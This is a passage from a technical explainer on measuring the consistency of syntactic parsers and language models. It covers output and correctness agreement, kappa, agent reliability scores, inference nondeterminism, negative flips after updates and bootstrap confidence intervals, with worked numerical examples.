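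They also checked whether inconsistency came only from shortcuts in the data, such as a word that happens to give away the answer. To find likely shortcuts, they trained a model on only the new piece of information, without the statement it bears on. A shortcut was unlikely where that model failed. Even there, the full model's agreement was only 84.0% to 93.5%, depending on the data, so shortcuts can't explain all of the inconsistency.

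### When two wrong outputs differ

Srikanth and colleagues suggest that their method extends to any task in which answers are either right or wrong. Correctness agreement can be calculated for a parser, but it counts any two wrong trees as agreeing, even if the trees differ. Someone who has to work around the errors, like whoever wrote the quiz rule, needs to know whether the wrong trees are the same.

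Suppose a parser gets 30 of the 50 versions in a batch right. The wrong outputs form two error clusters, one of 12 (24% of the batch) and one of 8 (16%). A random pair of outputs falls into one of four groups.

| Pair | Same output? | Same correctness? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Yes | Yes | 0.6² = 0.36 |
| Both wrong, same output | Yes | Yes | 0.24² + 0.16² = 0.083 |
| Both wrong, different outputs | No | Yes | 2 × 0.24 × 0.16 = 0.077 |
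| One right, one wrong | No | No | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 |

Output agreement is the sum of the top two rows, 0.44. Correctness agreement also includes the third row and comes to 0.52. (Over distinct pairs, the four probabilities are 0.355, 0.077, 0.078 and 0.490.)

If all 20 wrong outputs were identical, output agreement would rise to 0.52, and if all 20 were different, it would fall to 0.37. Accuracy would stay at 60% and correctness agreement at 0.52 in both cases, even though a developer would have one error to work around in the first case and 20 in the second.

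A fifth group contains pairs whose outputs differ but are both correct. This can happen when an input has several correct outputs, as a database question often does. These pairs lower output agreement even though the parser made no error. To account for this, one can compare canonical forms or query results, or report the group separately. If every input in a batch has only one correct output, the group is empty and output agreement can't exceed correctness agreement.

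How far the most common output can be trusted also depends on how the wrong outputs are distributed. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that a large majority can be wrong only if a single wrong answer accounts for it. If no wrong answer makes up more than 1/*L* of all the wrong answers, then any answer given more than 1/*L* of the time must be right. With *L* = 3, a share of 34% would be enough.

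Errors tend to be more concentrated than this. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* estimates a median *L* of between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, for cases where the model's most common answer was wrong. At these medians, the threshold would be a majority of 67% to 75%, and cases with more concentrated errors would need a larger majority.

### Ten different wrong trees

The two measures differ sharply in Kalpakchi and Boye's most fragmented batch. The parser got every version wrong, so any two outputs have the same correctness, and correctness agreement is 1, the maximum.

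The ten clusters, however, have only 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 8 members. Among these 46 trees (the list leaves out four of the 50) there are 1,035 distinct pairs. The number of pairs within the clusters is

1 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 6 + 10 + 10 + 15 + 21 + 28 = 100

so output agreement is 100/1,035, or about 0.10. Nine times out of ten, changing the year changed the parser's mistake.

The four missing trees and the repeated numbers in the list do not affect this result much. If the missing trees all belonged to the largest cluster, output agreement would be 0.11, and if each differed from every other tree, it would be 0.08. Besides 1505, the random draw produced 1413, 1564 and 1759 twice, and each of these pairs lies within one cluster. Counting each number once leaves 42 trees and 861 pairs, of which 82 match, so output agreement is still about 0.10.

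The same gap appears across the English training data. The means and standard deviations that Kalpakchi and Boye give imply a correctness agreement of about 0.99, but 73 of the 223 batches (33%) contain at least two different trees. The parser got most of these sentences wrong whatever the year, and correctness agreement doesn't count a change from one wrong tree to another.

Instead of output agreement, some studies use entropy, which measures how evenly outputs are spread over the alternatives. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) scores a set of *n* answers to multiple-choice questions as 1 − *H*/log(*n*), where *H* is the entropy. The score is 1 if all answers are the same and 0 if all are different. It doesn't depend on which answer is correct, but it overstates agreement in large batches. The ten-cluster batch scores 0.42, although only a tenth of its pairs match.

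The entropy score also depends on the size of the batch. If the outputs are split evenly between two structures, the score is 0 in a batch of two and 0.82 in a batch of 50. Output agreement depends less on batch size. For the same split, it is necessarily 0 in a batch of two, because the only pair differs, and 0.49 in a batch of 50. Output agreement is also simply the share of output pairs that match, whereas the entropy score has no simple meaning.

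### Correcting for accuracy with Cohen's kappa

A parser with 95% accuracy will usually be right on both of two unrelated sentences. Its correctness agreement will therefore be high, so researchers often subtract the agreement expected by chance. The standard tool is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to compare two people who answer the same questionnaire or label the same data.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted kappa to measure whether two observers make errors on the same inputs. They call the result error consistency. If the observers have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and make their errors independently, the expected agreement is

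*c*exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

The observed agreement *c*obs is the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong. Kappa is the excess over chance, divided by the largest possible excess:

*κ* = (*c*obs − *c*exp) / (1 − *c*exp)

A kappa of 1 means that two observers fail on exactly the same inputs, and 0 means that their errors overlap no more than chance would predict. Geirhos and colleagues used kappa to compare people with neural networks that classify images, and found a difference that accuracy alone could not have shown. On line drawings and on images with misleading textures, the networks' errors were very consistent with each other, but the kappa between networks and people was close to zero.

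The name "error consistency" can mislead, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge, because the measure also counts inputs that both observers get right. The measure also doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers, so if a person mistakes a picture of a cat for a dog and a network mistakes it for a car, they are counted as agreeing.

To apply kappa to an edit, one can treat the parser on the original sentences as one observer and the same parser on the edited sentences as the other. If its accuracy is *A* on both, the chance agreement is *A*² + (1 − *A*)², which equals the minimum for correctness agreement derived above. It follows that

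*κ* = 1 − (share of the variance due to wording)

For an accuracy of 80% and a correctness agreement of 0.90, the share due to wording is 31% and kappa is 0.69. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa, when both accuracies are equal, as the probability that one observer copies the other's response, if it otherwise responds independently with the same accuracy. A kappa of 0.69 corresponds to a parser that repeats its success or failure on the original sentence 69% of the time and otherwise parses independently with 80% accuracy.

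This adjustment removes the agreement that accuracy alone produces, but kappa still depends on accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this, and Klein and colleagues work out the consequences. When neither observer makes any errors, the formula divides by zero. When exactly one observer makes no errors, kappa is always 0. This makes kappa misleading for consistency tests that edit only sentences the parser originally got right. Accuracy on the originals is then 100% by design, so kappa is 0 even if the parser gets just one edited sentence in a thousand wrong.

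Unequal accuracies also limit how high kappa can be. Suppose an edit lowers accuracy from 95% to 70%. Observed agreement can be at most 75%, because the parser must go from right to wrong on at least a quarter of the sentences. Chance agreement is 68%, so kappa can't exceed 0.07/0.32, or 0.22. A low kappa may therefore reflect the drop in accuracy and be weak evidence of whether the same sentences remain difficult.

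When a parser is nearly perfect, a single sentence can also change kappa by about 0.1. For example, if a parser makes errors on 10 of 1,000 original sentences and on 10 of the edited versions, kappa is 0.49 when 5 sentences are wrong in both versions and 0.60 when 6 are.

A chance correction can be applied to the outputs themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces one such measure, CAPA, to compare language models. The correction would make little difference for dependency trees, because two sentences of ordinary length rarely have the same tree by chance. It is more useful when only a few outputs are possible, as with multiple-choice questions or a JSON field that can only be "yes" or "no".

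### Reliability scores for AI agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures for agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as web browsers and databases. Two of the measures raise the same questions about correctness that arise for parsers.

One is outcome consistency. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times with identical instructions and recorded the share of successes, *p*. The score for the task is

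(2*p* − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Correctness agreement, *C* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)², equals (1 + (2*p* − 1)²)/2, so the score for each task is 2*C* − 1, which rescales *C* to run from 0 to 1. The score measures repeatability because the instructions didn't change between runs. The same formula would work for five paraphrases of the instructions.

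According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an earlier version of the formula mistakenly used an estimate of the variance that is slightly too large for this purpose. The result was negative for every task that an agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed, and the program then set it to zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore got the same score as one that succeeded three times out of five. The corrected formula gives them scores of 0.36 and 0.04, respectively.

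An agent that succeeds or fails at random, with equal probability, should score 0. But with only five runs, it can't succeed exactly half the time, and its average score is 0.2. This is the small-batch problem again, and counting distinct pairs of runs would solve it.

Outcome consistency is not fully independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures that way. An agent with accuracy *A* can score no lower than (2*A* − 1)². If differences between runs of the same task always accounted for 40% of the variance in success, an agent with 20% accuracy would score 0.74, one with 50% accuracy 0.60, and one with 80% accuracy 0.74 again.

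An agent can be consistent without being accurate. On Princeton's tracker, the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeds 16.7% of the time but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, mainly because of tasks it fails every time. An agent with 50.3% accuracy has the lowest consistency, 0.55, and one with 80.0% accuracy has 0.85.

### Ratios of accuracies

The other relevant measure, prompt robustness, is accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. Because it compares averages, changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks, and paraphrasing makes it fail 15 of those but complete 15 that it had failed, the ratio is 1, even though the outcome changed for 30 tasks.

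For example, when the agent with an outcome consistency of 0.55 runs the same task twice with identical instructions, the outcomes differ about 28% of the time. Yet it has the highest prompt robustness of all 15 agents, 0.96. Since its individual results vary even when the instructions stay the same, they must also vary at least somewhat when the instructions change, but its average hardly changes.

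Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured how often changes in individual answers cancel out in overall accuracy. They tested 13 language models, the newest released in April 2025, on factual and mathematical questions, using paraphrases that had passed several automatic checks. Accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points, but for some models, the answers to up to 23% of the questions changed between right and wrong, and up to 47% of the batches contained conflicting results.

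For example, GPT-3.5 answered 52.3% of the original questions correctly on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Its average over all the wordings was 51.0%, which would give a ratio of 0.98. But its grade varied with the wording in 30.8% of the batches. For 16.5% of the questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade in the batch.

Faghih and colleagues graded each answer to factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and compared only the grades. This method counted two different wrong answers as consistent, so the true rate of conflicting answers must be at least as high as the rate they found. For mathematics, they compared the answers themselves, treating 0.25 and 1/4 as equal.

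Some studies report how many questions a model answers correctly in at least one wording and how many it answers correctly in every wording. The gap shows how much the model could gain from more consistent answers, but it grows with the number of wordings. If each wording has an independent 90% chance of success, a model gets all five wordings of a question right 59% of the time, but all ten only 35% of the time. These figures therefore aren't directly comparable between studies that use different numbers of wordings per question, whereas the rate at which pairs of different wordings get the same answer has the same expected value for any number of wordings.

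### Does reliability improve with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on GAIA and part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, calculations or work with files. In the 26 τ-bench tasks they used, an agent handles requests from airline customers. Their overall reliability score is the average of scores for consistency over repeated runs, robustness to paraphrases and technical faults, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success.

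Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but reliability improved much less. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where, according to Princeton's tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

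The agents coped well with technical faults such as search timeouts. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble for some of them, particularly on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can send an agent to different websites and the error grows with each step. A misreading does less damage on τ-bench because few sequences of actions are possible.

Outcome consistency tends to dip as accuracy approaches 50%, which could explain a small part of the slow progress, but it makes up only a ninth of the overall score. A more serious limitation is that Rabanser and colleagues used only one set of tools and instructions for each benchmark, and another set might have produced different results.

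Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability against the objection that a sufficiently accurate agent would automatically be reliable. They accept this for an agent that never fails, but point out that current agents are far from that. Of two agents with 80% accuracy, one might always fail on the same tasks, so its owner can give those tasks to a person. The other might fail on different tasks each time, so no task is safe to leave to it. The same argument applies to a parser that fails on the same fifth of its sentences whatever the year.

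### What should a study report?

Accuracy, output agreement and agreement among wrong outputs are enough to describe a parser's behaviour within its batches. The last is the probability that two wrong outputs from the same batch match.

Researchers already use a similar measure to compare different language models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calls it error agreement and reports it separately from how often two models fail together. In a statistical analysis of 2,485 pairs of models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a baseline agreement of about 60% when both models are wrong, compared with about 69% over all questions. A consistency test instead compares the same parser's outputs for two versions of an input.

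The table applies the three numbers, together with correctness agreement, to batches of 50 (46 for the ten clusters). All figures use distinct pairs.

| Batch | Accuracy | Output agreement | Agreement among wrong outputs | Correctness agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 100% | 1.00 | Undefined | 1.00 |
| All wrong in the same way | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten clusters, all wrong | 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
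| 30 right, wrong clusters of 12 and 8 | 60% | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The top three rows have the same correctness agreement. Accuracy separates the parser that is always right from the others, and output agreement separates the stable error from the ten unstable ones.

A study that reports the three numbers doesn't need to report correctness agreement as well, because readers can calculate it. Let *O* be output agreement, *W* agreement among wrong outputs and *q* the probability that two outputs are both right. The probability that both are wrong is then 1 − 2*A* + *q*. If each input has one correct output,

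*O* = *q* + (1 − 2*A* + *q*)*W*, and therefore *q* = (*O* − (1 − 2*A*)*W*) / (1 + *W*)

From *q* one can work out all four groups of pairs. Correctness agreement is 1 − 2*A* + 2*q*.

This calculation works for a whole test set if all batches are the same size and *W* pools the pairs of wrong outputs from every batch. Averaging *W* batch by batch can give a very different result. Suppose one batch has 50 identical wrong outputs and another has two that differ. The average of the two batches is 0.5, but 1,225 of the 1,226 pairs agree. The pooled figure describes a typical pair of errors, while the average gives a batch with two errors as much weight as one with 50. A study should state which it uses and how many batches were left out of the average because they had fewer than two wrong outputs.

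It should also state how it treats outputs that aren't valid structures, such as a query that won't run or a JSON record with a missing bracket. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* uses a strict rule, under which an answer its program can't read never agrees with anything, including another unreadable answer. But all invalid records have the same effect on a program that stops at any of them, so a lenient rule could count them as agreeing. A parser that returned the same broken record 50 times would have an output agreement of 0 under the strict rule and 1 under the lenient one.

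## How can the effect of an edit be told from chance?

Before attributing a difference in output to an edit, a tester needs to know how much the output varies when nobody edits the input.

A conventional dependency parser usually gives the same tree every time it reads the same sentence. Training fixes its weights, the numbers that determine its scores, and after that the parser does the same arithmetic on each reading and picks the tree with the highest score. Kalpakchi and Boye's most fragmented batch fits this, since each of the four numbers that appear twice in it gave the same tree both times.

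A language model writes its output one token at a time and normally picks each token at random, according to probabilities it calculates. Higher temperatures made outputs less repeatable in the STED experiment. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), so the output should be the same every time.

### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

In practice, greedy decoding often isn't repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Thinking Machines Lab, attributes this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the group affects the order in which the server adds numbers. The output can therefore depend on how busy the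 server is. If the size of the calculation stays the same, the result does too. In a test that Thinking Machines Lab suggests, one large multiplication is repeated 1,000 times and gives identical numbers each time.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small language model on each text twice alone and once in a group of 32. The two runs alone always gave the same results. In the group, the most probable next token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%). At all 62, the scores of the top two tokens had been almost equal.

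Such small rates add up over a long output. If each token independently had a 0.19% chance of changing, at least one token would change in about 17% of 100-token outputs and 53% of 400-token outputs. One changed token can also alter everything after it. In an SQL query, the change may be harmless, such as a different table alias, or it may select another column.

In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test, storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 removed all the changes but took roughly twice the memory and computation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes another solution, a mode of the serving program SGLang in which the order of additions doesn't depend on the size of the group. But people who use a model through a company's server often can't choose either. Hardware also affects the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical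 Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of up to 9% across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and group size.

A quick check of repeatability can be misleading. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that grouping did not change the scores for texts of 512 tokens, but groups of 8 or 16 changed them at about half of the positions for texts of 384 tokens. The check should therefore use the same inputs and server as the consistency test.

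### A majority of ten samples can change by chance

A common way to reduce random variation is to sample several outputs and keep the most frequent one, but this helps less than one might expect. Suppose a model writes structure A with probability 0.6 and structure B with probability 0.4, and an edit to the input does not change these probabilities. A tester takes ten samples for the original input and ten for the edited version, keeps the majority structure for each, and breaks ties at random.

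The number of A's among ten samples follows a binomial distribution. The probability of at least six is 0.633, and the probability of a tie is 0.201. A therefore wins with a probability of

0.633 + 0.201/2 = 0.733

The two majorities differ if A wins one vote and B wins the other:

2 × 0.733 × 0.267 = 0.39

The tester would therefore see a different structure 39% of the time, although the edit had no effect. Single samples would differ 48% of the time, so taking the majority of ten removes less than a fifth of the false alarms. With 100 samples for each input, the majorities would still differ about 4% of the time. The problem is worst when the two structures are almost equally likely. If their probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, majorities of ten would differ only 0.2% of the time.

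### Running the unedited input again

The simplest control is to run the parser another ten times on the unedited input and count how often the majority output differs from that of the first ten runs. If the two possible outputs have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the majorities differ 39% of the time. If the edit reversed those probabilities, the majorities for the original and edited inputs would differ 61% of the time. Subtracting the control's 39% leaves 22 percentage points that chance can't explain.

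Subtraction can also hide an effect. Suppose the model writes A and B equally often for the original, but always writes A after the edit. Two outputs for the original differ 50% of the time, and so do one output for the original and one for the edited version. Subtracting one rate from the other gives zero, even though the edit raised the frequency of A from 50% to 100%.

Repeating the edited input as well solves this. Let *pᵢ* be the probability of structure *i* before the edit and *qᵢ* its probability afterwards. Two single outputs, one from each input, differ with a probability of 1 − Σ*pᵢqᵢ*. Two outputs for the original differ with a probability of 1 − Σ*pᵢ*², and two for the edited input with a probability of 1 − Σ*qᵢ*². Subtracting the average of the last two from the first gives

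excess disagreement = ½ Σ(*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)²

The excess is zero only if the edit leaves every probability unchanged. In the example it is 0.25. Calculations from samples should again compare only distinct runs.

For a single sentence, a permutation test can show whether an edit changes the output more than chance would. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) sample the same number of outputs for the original and edited inputs, pool them, and repeatedly split the pool at random into two equal groups. If *c* of *B* random splits produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, the *p*-value is (1 + *c*)/(1 + *B*). They compare texts by the similarity of their embeddings, but for a parser one can compare how often each structure occurs.

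With ten samples per input, this test detects only large effects. If the split between A and B changes from 7–3 to 3–7, the *p*-value is about 0.18, and if it changes from 8–2 to 2–8, the *p*-value is 0.02. Testing many sentences also produces false alarms, up to 50 in 1,000 unaffected sentences at the usual threshold of 0.05. Rauba and colleagues therefore adjust for the number of tests.

### Splitting the variance

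With several edits and several runs of each, one can divide the variance in the outputs into a part within inputs and a part between edits. This works directly for numerical scores, or for correctness coded as 0 and 1. If *σ*²edit is the variance caused by the edits and *σ*²run the variance between identical runs, the averages of *r* runs per version vary by

*σ*²edit + *σ*²run / *r*

A study with one run per version can't separate the effect of an edit from the variation between runs. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, separates the two in simulated ratings of language learners' requests. For a single simulated model, the wording of the instructions changes the ratings of individual requests with a variance of 0.124, and repeated runs add 0.108. With one run per wording, the measured variance would be 0.232, nearly twice the variance due to wording. Averaging five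 runs per wording would reduce it to 0.146.

Repeated runs of a single wording, by contrast, give consistent results (their reliability in Kishore's data is between 0.91 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect), but they can't show the effect of wording because the wording never changes. At the extreme, a parser with fixed weights produces the same tree every time it runs on the same sentence, yet it may still produce a different tree each time the year in that sentence is changed.

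The shares of variance due to repeated runs and to the prompt vary widely with the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) measured how many ideas language models produced and how original the ideas were. For the number of ideas, repeated runs accounted for 33.7% of the variance and the prompt for 4.2%. For originality, the prompt accounted for 36.4% and repeated runs for 10.6%. A control from one task therefore can't be reused for another.

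### Paraphrases and repeated runs for JSON

*Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2026) tested eight open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on assigning 4,000 short news articles to one of four categories. The models had to return a JSON record with the category label, a passage copied from the article to justify it, and a list of three copied phrases. Each model ran the original instructions and three paraphrases of them three times each, at a temperature of 0.2.

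The study measured the choice of label separately from the format. It counted any identifiable label, even if the surrounding record was broken. The table compares labels across identical runs and across paraphrases, and shows how often the output contained readable JSON.

| Model | Same label in three identical runs | Same label after each paraphrase | JSON found, original wording | JSON found, each paraphrase |
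|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 87.8% | 82.7%, 91.9%, 93.9% | 94.7% | 14.8%, 27.8%, 96.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.2% | 91.8%, 92.8%, 90.8% | 97.1% | 96.0%, 97.5%, 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97.7% | 94.1%, 95.4%, 95.3% | 98.6% | 31.2%, 97.9%, 30.9% |
| Falcon3 7B | 93.8% | 95.7%, 95.1%, 95.3% | 96.8% | 95.1%, 98.1%, 97.7% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 97.2% | 90.1%, 96.0%, 94.2% | 98.4% | 98.8%, 99.2%, 98.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 34.0% | 20.4%, 30.4%, 35.4% | 38.2% | 28.9%, 88.6%, 14.1% |
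| Granite 3.3 8B | 95.8% | 95.2%, 91.0%, 95.4% | 97.3% | 98.1%, 97.9%, 84.7% |
| LFM2 8B | 94.7% | 93.7%, 92.9%, 93.6% | 97.4% | 98.0%, 98.0%, 96.1% |

One label column counts agreement among three runs and the other counts agreement between two outputs, so they can't be directly subtracted. Two runs must agree at least as often as three do, so the control gives a minimum for agreement between two runs. For five of the eight models, agreement after every paraphrase is below that minimum, mostly by less than five percentage points. Falcon3 shows no sign of an effect on labels.

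The changes in format are far too large to be random. Qwen2.5 produced parseable JSON in all three runs of the original wording for 98.4% of the articles, but two of the paraphrases reduced this to about 31%. In the published example, it chose the right category, *Sports*, but wrote the three phrases one after another without the brackets that make them a list, so a program that expects valid JSON would reject the answer even though a person could read it.

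Differences in meaning between the paraphrases may explain some of the failures. The original instructions and the second paraphrase say that the phrases must form a *list*, while the other two paraphrases ask only for three phrases. Qwen2.5 failed with exactly those two. Maiti and Chowdhury treat all four versions as equivalent, but dropping a requirement is a relevant edit. The missing requirement doesn't explain all the results, since Llama 3 also failed with the second paraphrase, which includes it, and did well with the third, which doesn't.

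The test for readable JSON was also lenient, because an output passed if a program could find the record in it, even among other text. The instructions asked for only JSON, but no model complied in more than about 15% of its outputs under any wording.

### When the model itself changes

Retraining or replacing a parser is another source of variation, even if each version is perfectly repeatable. Cai and colleagues measure it with negative flips, cases that the old parser got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate (NFR) is their share of all cases, and the negative flip impact (NFI) is their share of the new parser's errors:

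NFI = NFR / error rate of the new parser

In their 2022 experiment with random seeds, the NFR was 3.67% for the biaffine parser, as mentioned earlier, and 3.44% for the stack-pointer parser, which builds a tree step by step. The NFI was about 10% for both, so about one in ten of the wrong trees had been right before retraining.

Negative flips can occur even when accuracy improves. Replacing the biaffine parser with the stack-pointer parser raised exact match by 1.95 percentage points but made 3.84% of the trees newly wrong. The stack-pointer parser must therefore have corrected 5.79%, so nearly one tree in ten went from right to wrong or the reverse. The total share of trees that changed was probably higher, because flips don't include changes from one wrong tree to another.

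To reduce negative flips, Cai and colleagues developed backward-congruent re-ranking. The new parser produces ten trees for a sentence, with some of its network's units randomly switched off each time so that the trees differ. The system returns the tree to which the old parser assigns the highest probability. The table compares this method with training the new parser on the old parser's output (distillation) and with averaging the scores of five new parsers (ensemble). The figures are from another set of training runs and do not take relation labels into account.

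| Replacing biaffine with stack-pointer | Exact match | NFR | NFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New parser alone | 66.03% | 3.73% | 10.98% |
| Distillation | 66.11% | 3.62% | 10.68% |
| Ensemble | 67.21% | 2.83% | 8.62% |
| Re-ranking | 66.76% | 1.20% | 3.60% |

Re-ranking removed about two thirds of the negative flips and slightly improved accuracy, but it also lost some corrections. The old parser's exact match was 63.88%, so the new parser alone must have corrected 5.88% of the trees, and the re-ranked system only 4.08%. Re-ranking also requires keeping both parsers in memory. For a semantic parser that moved to a larger language model, re-ranking lowered the negative flip rate from 3.16% to 0.69%.

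Later studies found the same problem in updates to language models. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports more negative flips when the gain in accuracy is small, and reduces them by up to about 40% with a small trained add-on. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict which correct answers an update would turn wrong, so that the old model could handle those questions. No single warning sign worked best for every task and update. They describe three tests that each sent the riskiest 10% of questions to the old model. Only one clearly improved accuracy, by 1.8 points. They define the NFR as a share of the cases that the old model got right, which gives higher numbers and would raise the biaffine parser's 3.67% to 5.7%.

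These studies mostly compare a single output from each version, so some of the flips may be random. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, sampling each model ten times per question. With greedy decoding, 329 answers changed between right and wrong, but 83 of these changes (25%) were not reliable when judged by the ten samples. Greedy decoding also missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes (42%), because a model's chance of success can shift considerably without changing its most probable answer.

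Cacioli's threshold for a reliable change is an average over all questions and is too lenient for some. Under it, a difference of two correct answers in ten counts as reliable. If both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, chance alone produces a difference at least that large about half the time. Cacioli reports that using separate thresholds for easy and hard questions classified even more changes as reliable, but ten samples are still few for questions of medium difficulty.

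### Resampling whole batches

Even a parser that never varies leaves some uncertainty, because a test contains only a sample of all possible sentences. The edited versions of one sentence are not independent observations, since they share the same words and often the same error. If each batch has *m* versions and the correlation between their results is *ρ*, the variance of the average is larger than for independent sentences by a factor of

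1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

This follows from the clustered standard error that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for related questions. With 50 versions and a correlation of 1, the factor is 50, so together the versions provide no more information than one sentence.

In Kalpakchi and Boye's English training data, 33% of batches had differing trees. Treating the 223 sentences as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 39%. Wrongly treating the 11,150 edited versions as independent observations would make the interval only a seventh as wide.

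For more complicated measures, such as output agreement or kappa, one can estimate the interval with a bootstrap:

1. Draw as many batches as the test contains, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all edited versions and repeated runs of each chosen batch together.
3. Recalculate the measure.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

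A comparison of two parsers should use the same draw of batches for both. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) takes this approach, resampling its 24 tables rather than their 154 altered versions. But 24 is a small number, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the method underestimates uncertainty when there are few groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that standard formulas for confidence intervals are also unreliable on small tests.

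Klein and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate how precisely one can measure kappa. In their simulations, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, and they recommend at least 1,000. They also recommend an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%, because kappa becomes unstable when errors are rare. If a parser makes only two errors on the original sentences, about 14% of the bootstrap samples will contain neither, making kappa zero or undefined. Their trials were separate images, so for a consistency test the minimum of 1,000 should apply to the number of batches, not edited sentences.

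A consistency test of a sampled model needs at least two runs of every version to measure random variation, but beyond that, extra model calls are usually better used on new sentences than on more runs. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) compared ways to divide a fixed number of model calls when estimating accuracy on MMLU. Asking each question three times in the same wording led to an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as adding new questions first, then new wordings once the questions ran out.

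## How consistent are syntactic parsers?

Conventional parsers usually give the same output for the same input, so one run on each version of a sentence is enough to show the effect of an edit. Researchers have tested grammatical mistakes, misspellings, missing and extra punctuation, changed years and nonsense words. The experiments described here date from 2004 to 2024, so they show which edits affect a parser's output but not how often today's best parsers would fail.

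### Grammatical mistakes

*Parsing Ungrammatical Input* (Foster, 2004) paired ungrammatical English sentences with corrected versions and ran a statistical parser by Eugene Charniak on both. Foster treated the parser's own tree for the corrected sentence as the gold tree. If a sentence had several possible corrections, Foster used the one whose tree was most similar to the tree for the ungrammatical sentence, which favored the parser.

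According to Kakkonen, the parser returned the same analysis for the correct and incorrect versions of a sentence in 32% of cases, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of mistake. It was over 70% for agreement errors and wrong prepositions, but only 20% when the wrong word belonged to a different part of speech from the right one, as in "I love then both", where the adverb *then* replaces the pronoun *them*. In an agreement error such as "The contrasts was startling", the subject is still a noun.

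In a later article, *Treebanks Gone Bad*, Foster points out that a parser can analyse the faulty sentence correctly and the corrected one wrongly. The comparison then counts a correct tree as a failure. To solve this, Foster created a program that inserts common mistakes into treebank sentences and adjusts the gold trees to match. Two newer parsers also lost accuracy on these sentences, this time measured against the adjusted gold trees.

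Some mistakes in the input should change part of the output. According to *Evaluating the Morphosyntactic Well-formedness of Generated Texts* (2021), when a word has the wrong ending, the tagger should ideally report the features of the written form, and the dependency links should stay the same. In "The contrasts was startling", *contrasts* should be tagged as plural and remain the subject. Requiring every feature to match would count this as inconsistent, so for such edits it makes sense to compare only the links and their labels.

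### Misspelt words

Kakkonen's 2008 test needed no gold trees. Kakkonen took 19 sentences from a web page and misspelt one, two or three words by deleting, adding or swapping a character, so that no misspelling formed another English word. Added characters came from neighbouring keys, as in real typing errors. This produced 443 misspelt sentences, of which 255 had one misspelling, 94 had two and 94 had three.

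The table shows how often each parser returned exactly the same structure as it did for the correct sentence. The labelled score also requires all labels to match.

| Parser | Unlabelled: 1, 2, 3 misspellings | Labelled: 1, 2, 3 misspellings |
|---|---|---|
| C&C | 72.9%, 62.8%, 40.4% | 60.8%, 34.0%, 14.9% |
| StatCCG | 72.6%, 41.5%, 30.9% | 58.8%, 27.7%, 20.2% |
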